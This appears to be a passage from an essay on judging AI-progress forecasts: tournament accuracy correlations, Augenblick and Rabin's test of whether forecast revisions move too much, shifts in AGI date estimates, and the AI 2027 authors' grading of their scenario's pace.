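On balance, a short-range record is better at exposing a bad method than at confirming a good one. If a trend line fails badly after one year, there is little reason to trust it for ten, but even if it succeeds, the growth-rate error in the table above could still appear later.

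### What the 2022 tournament found

The most direct comparison so far comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants made short-run forecasts and estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Once 38 short-run questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

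In this group, accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar ranges of views about the risk, so selecting the accurate ones would hardly change the overall estimate. This undermines the argument that everyone else should defer to the most accurate forecasters because they think the risk is low (or high).

Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so the result does not show that short-run skill is useless over the long run. Skilled forecasters might have the same average opinion as the rest but better reasons for it, or they might be better at other long-range questions. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate forecasters shared an opinion, not that the opinion was correct.

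Luck in the short-run scores could also have hidden a real relationship. Suppose lasting skill explained only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear, on average, as

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

With all 169 participants in the comparison, a standard test would miss a correlation of this size about half the time.

The accuracy score also combined different subjects. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who was generally optimistic about technology would have done well on AI and badly on climate, and their total score would not show this difference.

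More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will let researchers compare short-run accuracy with accuracy five to eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

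### Testing revisions before the outcome is known

A rational forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, and this can be tested while a question is still open. If someone says 30% today but expects to say 50% next month, they have a reason to raise the forecast now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might state later. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

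Augenblick and Rabin base a test on two quantities. The movement of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is also a reliable forecaster's expected Brier score. For a rational forecaster whose probability goes from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>T</sub>,

expected total of (p<sub>t+1</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>)² = expected value of p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) − p<sub>T</sub>(1 − p<sub>T</sub>).

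In words, people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become correspondingly more certain. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to r,

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r).

When the forecaster states p, the first factor on the right is already fixed, and the second averages zero because the revision is unpredictable. The left side therefore averages zero too, and summing the revisions gives the identity.

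Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins. The forecast that both will land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

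Now suppose someone's forecast that AI will reach some milestone goes from 30% to 50%, then to 40%, then to 70%:

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

The forecaster's probability has changed a lot, but the forecaster is no more certain than at the start, because 30% and 70% are equally far from 50%. This proves little, since the identity holds only on average. In the coin example, even a rational forecaster has an excess of 0.125 whenever the first coin lands heads.

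For a forecast that starts at 30% and runs until the question resolves, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a rational forecaster at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 2.48. Reaching that limit would take 62 swings of 20 percentage points each. The limit is conservative, and they believe the true one is much lower, but a total of 0.14 is still far below it.

A single path can't show that someone moves too little, either. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 24 months and would come without warning. The forecast should slip a little after every month in which nothing happens. If the milestone doesn't arrive in that time, the total movement is only about 0.01, although uncertainty falls by 0.25. A rational forecaster would produce this steady slide, even though it can look like stubbornness. On average, large jumps in the cases where the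 milestone does arrive make up the difference.

The practical test averages the excess over many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 22 paths like the one in the table. They also assume that observations are independent, but forecast revisions on related AI questions are not.

In their data, the geopolitical forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Overreacting to news or neglecting base rates can produce this excess movement, while underreacting produces too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

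Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable. If someone gives every AI milestone a 10% chance and never revises, their forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass perfectly while the questions remain open, even if most of the milestones will happen. The test also can't detect mistakes in revisions that start from exactly 50%, where the factor 2p − 1 is zero.

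### What shifting dates for general AI can show

In March 2023, Leong's post reported that Metaculus forecast a weak form of general AI in two years and a stronger form in ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that estimates based on capability thresholds like Metaculus's have shifted from 50 years away to five, counted from 2025. This comparison is only a rough guide because it comes from a footnote that doesn't date the earlier estimate, in a text drafted mainly by language models and checked by people.

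Whether a shift of 45 years shows that the earlier forecast was poor depends on how uncertain that forecast was. For forecasts of a number's expected value, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. A revision of 45 years is unremarkable if the forecaster's original distribution had a standard deviation of 50 years, but should almost never happen if the standard deviation was 10 years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of expected values is suspicious by itself, because any series could be common if the range of possible outcomes were wide enough.

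The identity applies to means rather than medians, and someone who thinks general AI may never arrive has no mean date. A platform's median can also shift because different people take part. A better measure is the probability that general AI arrives before a fixed date, such as 2040, as stated by the same people each time. That probability always lies between 0 and 1, so it has a fixed scale, which a date lacks.

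LEAP's AGI dates come from a single survey, so there are no revisions to test. But the panel has forecast twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Panelists gave a probability for each level, so the test could be applied to their individual answers by adding up movement and uncertainty across all the levels. The averages aren't enough, because they hide revisions in opposite directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Even the individual answers would include only one revision per panelist, all in response to the same nine months of news.

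The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then slightly earlier by August 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to the commentator Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

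Zvi argues that forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast they were working. If so, the forecasters underreacted, which the movement test could in principle detect. But an evaluator can't tell from one large revision whether a forecaster was slow to update or responded reasonably to surprising news. The project publishes dated forecasts as full distributions, so an evaluator could eventually track its probability of arrival before a given year, such as 2030.

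### How AI 2027's authors grade their scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might advance to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. The scenario included many figures that its authors could later check, and their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expressed the results as a pace. A pace of 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

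OpenAI's valuation, for example, grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slower than predicted, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

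The overall result in February 2026 was about 65%, but it depended on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging by category, which stops computing power from dominating, gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Results also depended on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the trajectory they had originally published, which contained an error.

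By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, up from 65%. They had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

The latest figure covers only one part of the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the speedup has already reached the level the scenario described for five months later. In the February grading, AI's contribution to research had been behind schedule. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check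 the estimate.

Other measures show a much slower pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. In the data he uses on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario projected.

The pace of progress so far is still useful evidence about dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it. His caution seems justified, since the calculation assumes a constant pace and the scenario is largely about progress speeding up.

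However, the pace can't show whether the authors' probabilities were reliable, because the scenario is a single path without probabilities. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Reaching that point in 2030 would mean progress at 33% to 40% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 75% is therefore much faster than Lifland's median forecast implied.

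Testing reliability would require knowing how likely the authors thought each pace was. A future scenario could provide these probabilities by giving an 80% range for each figure, but many of the figures would still rise or fall together.
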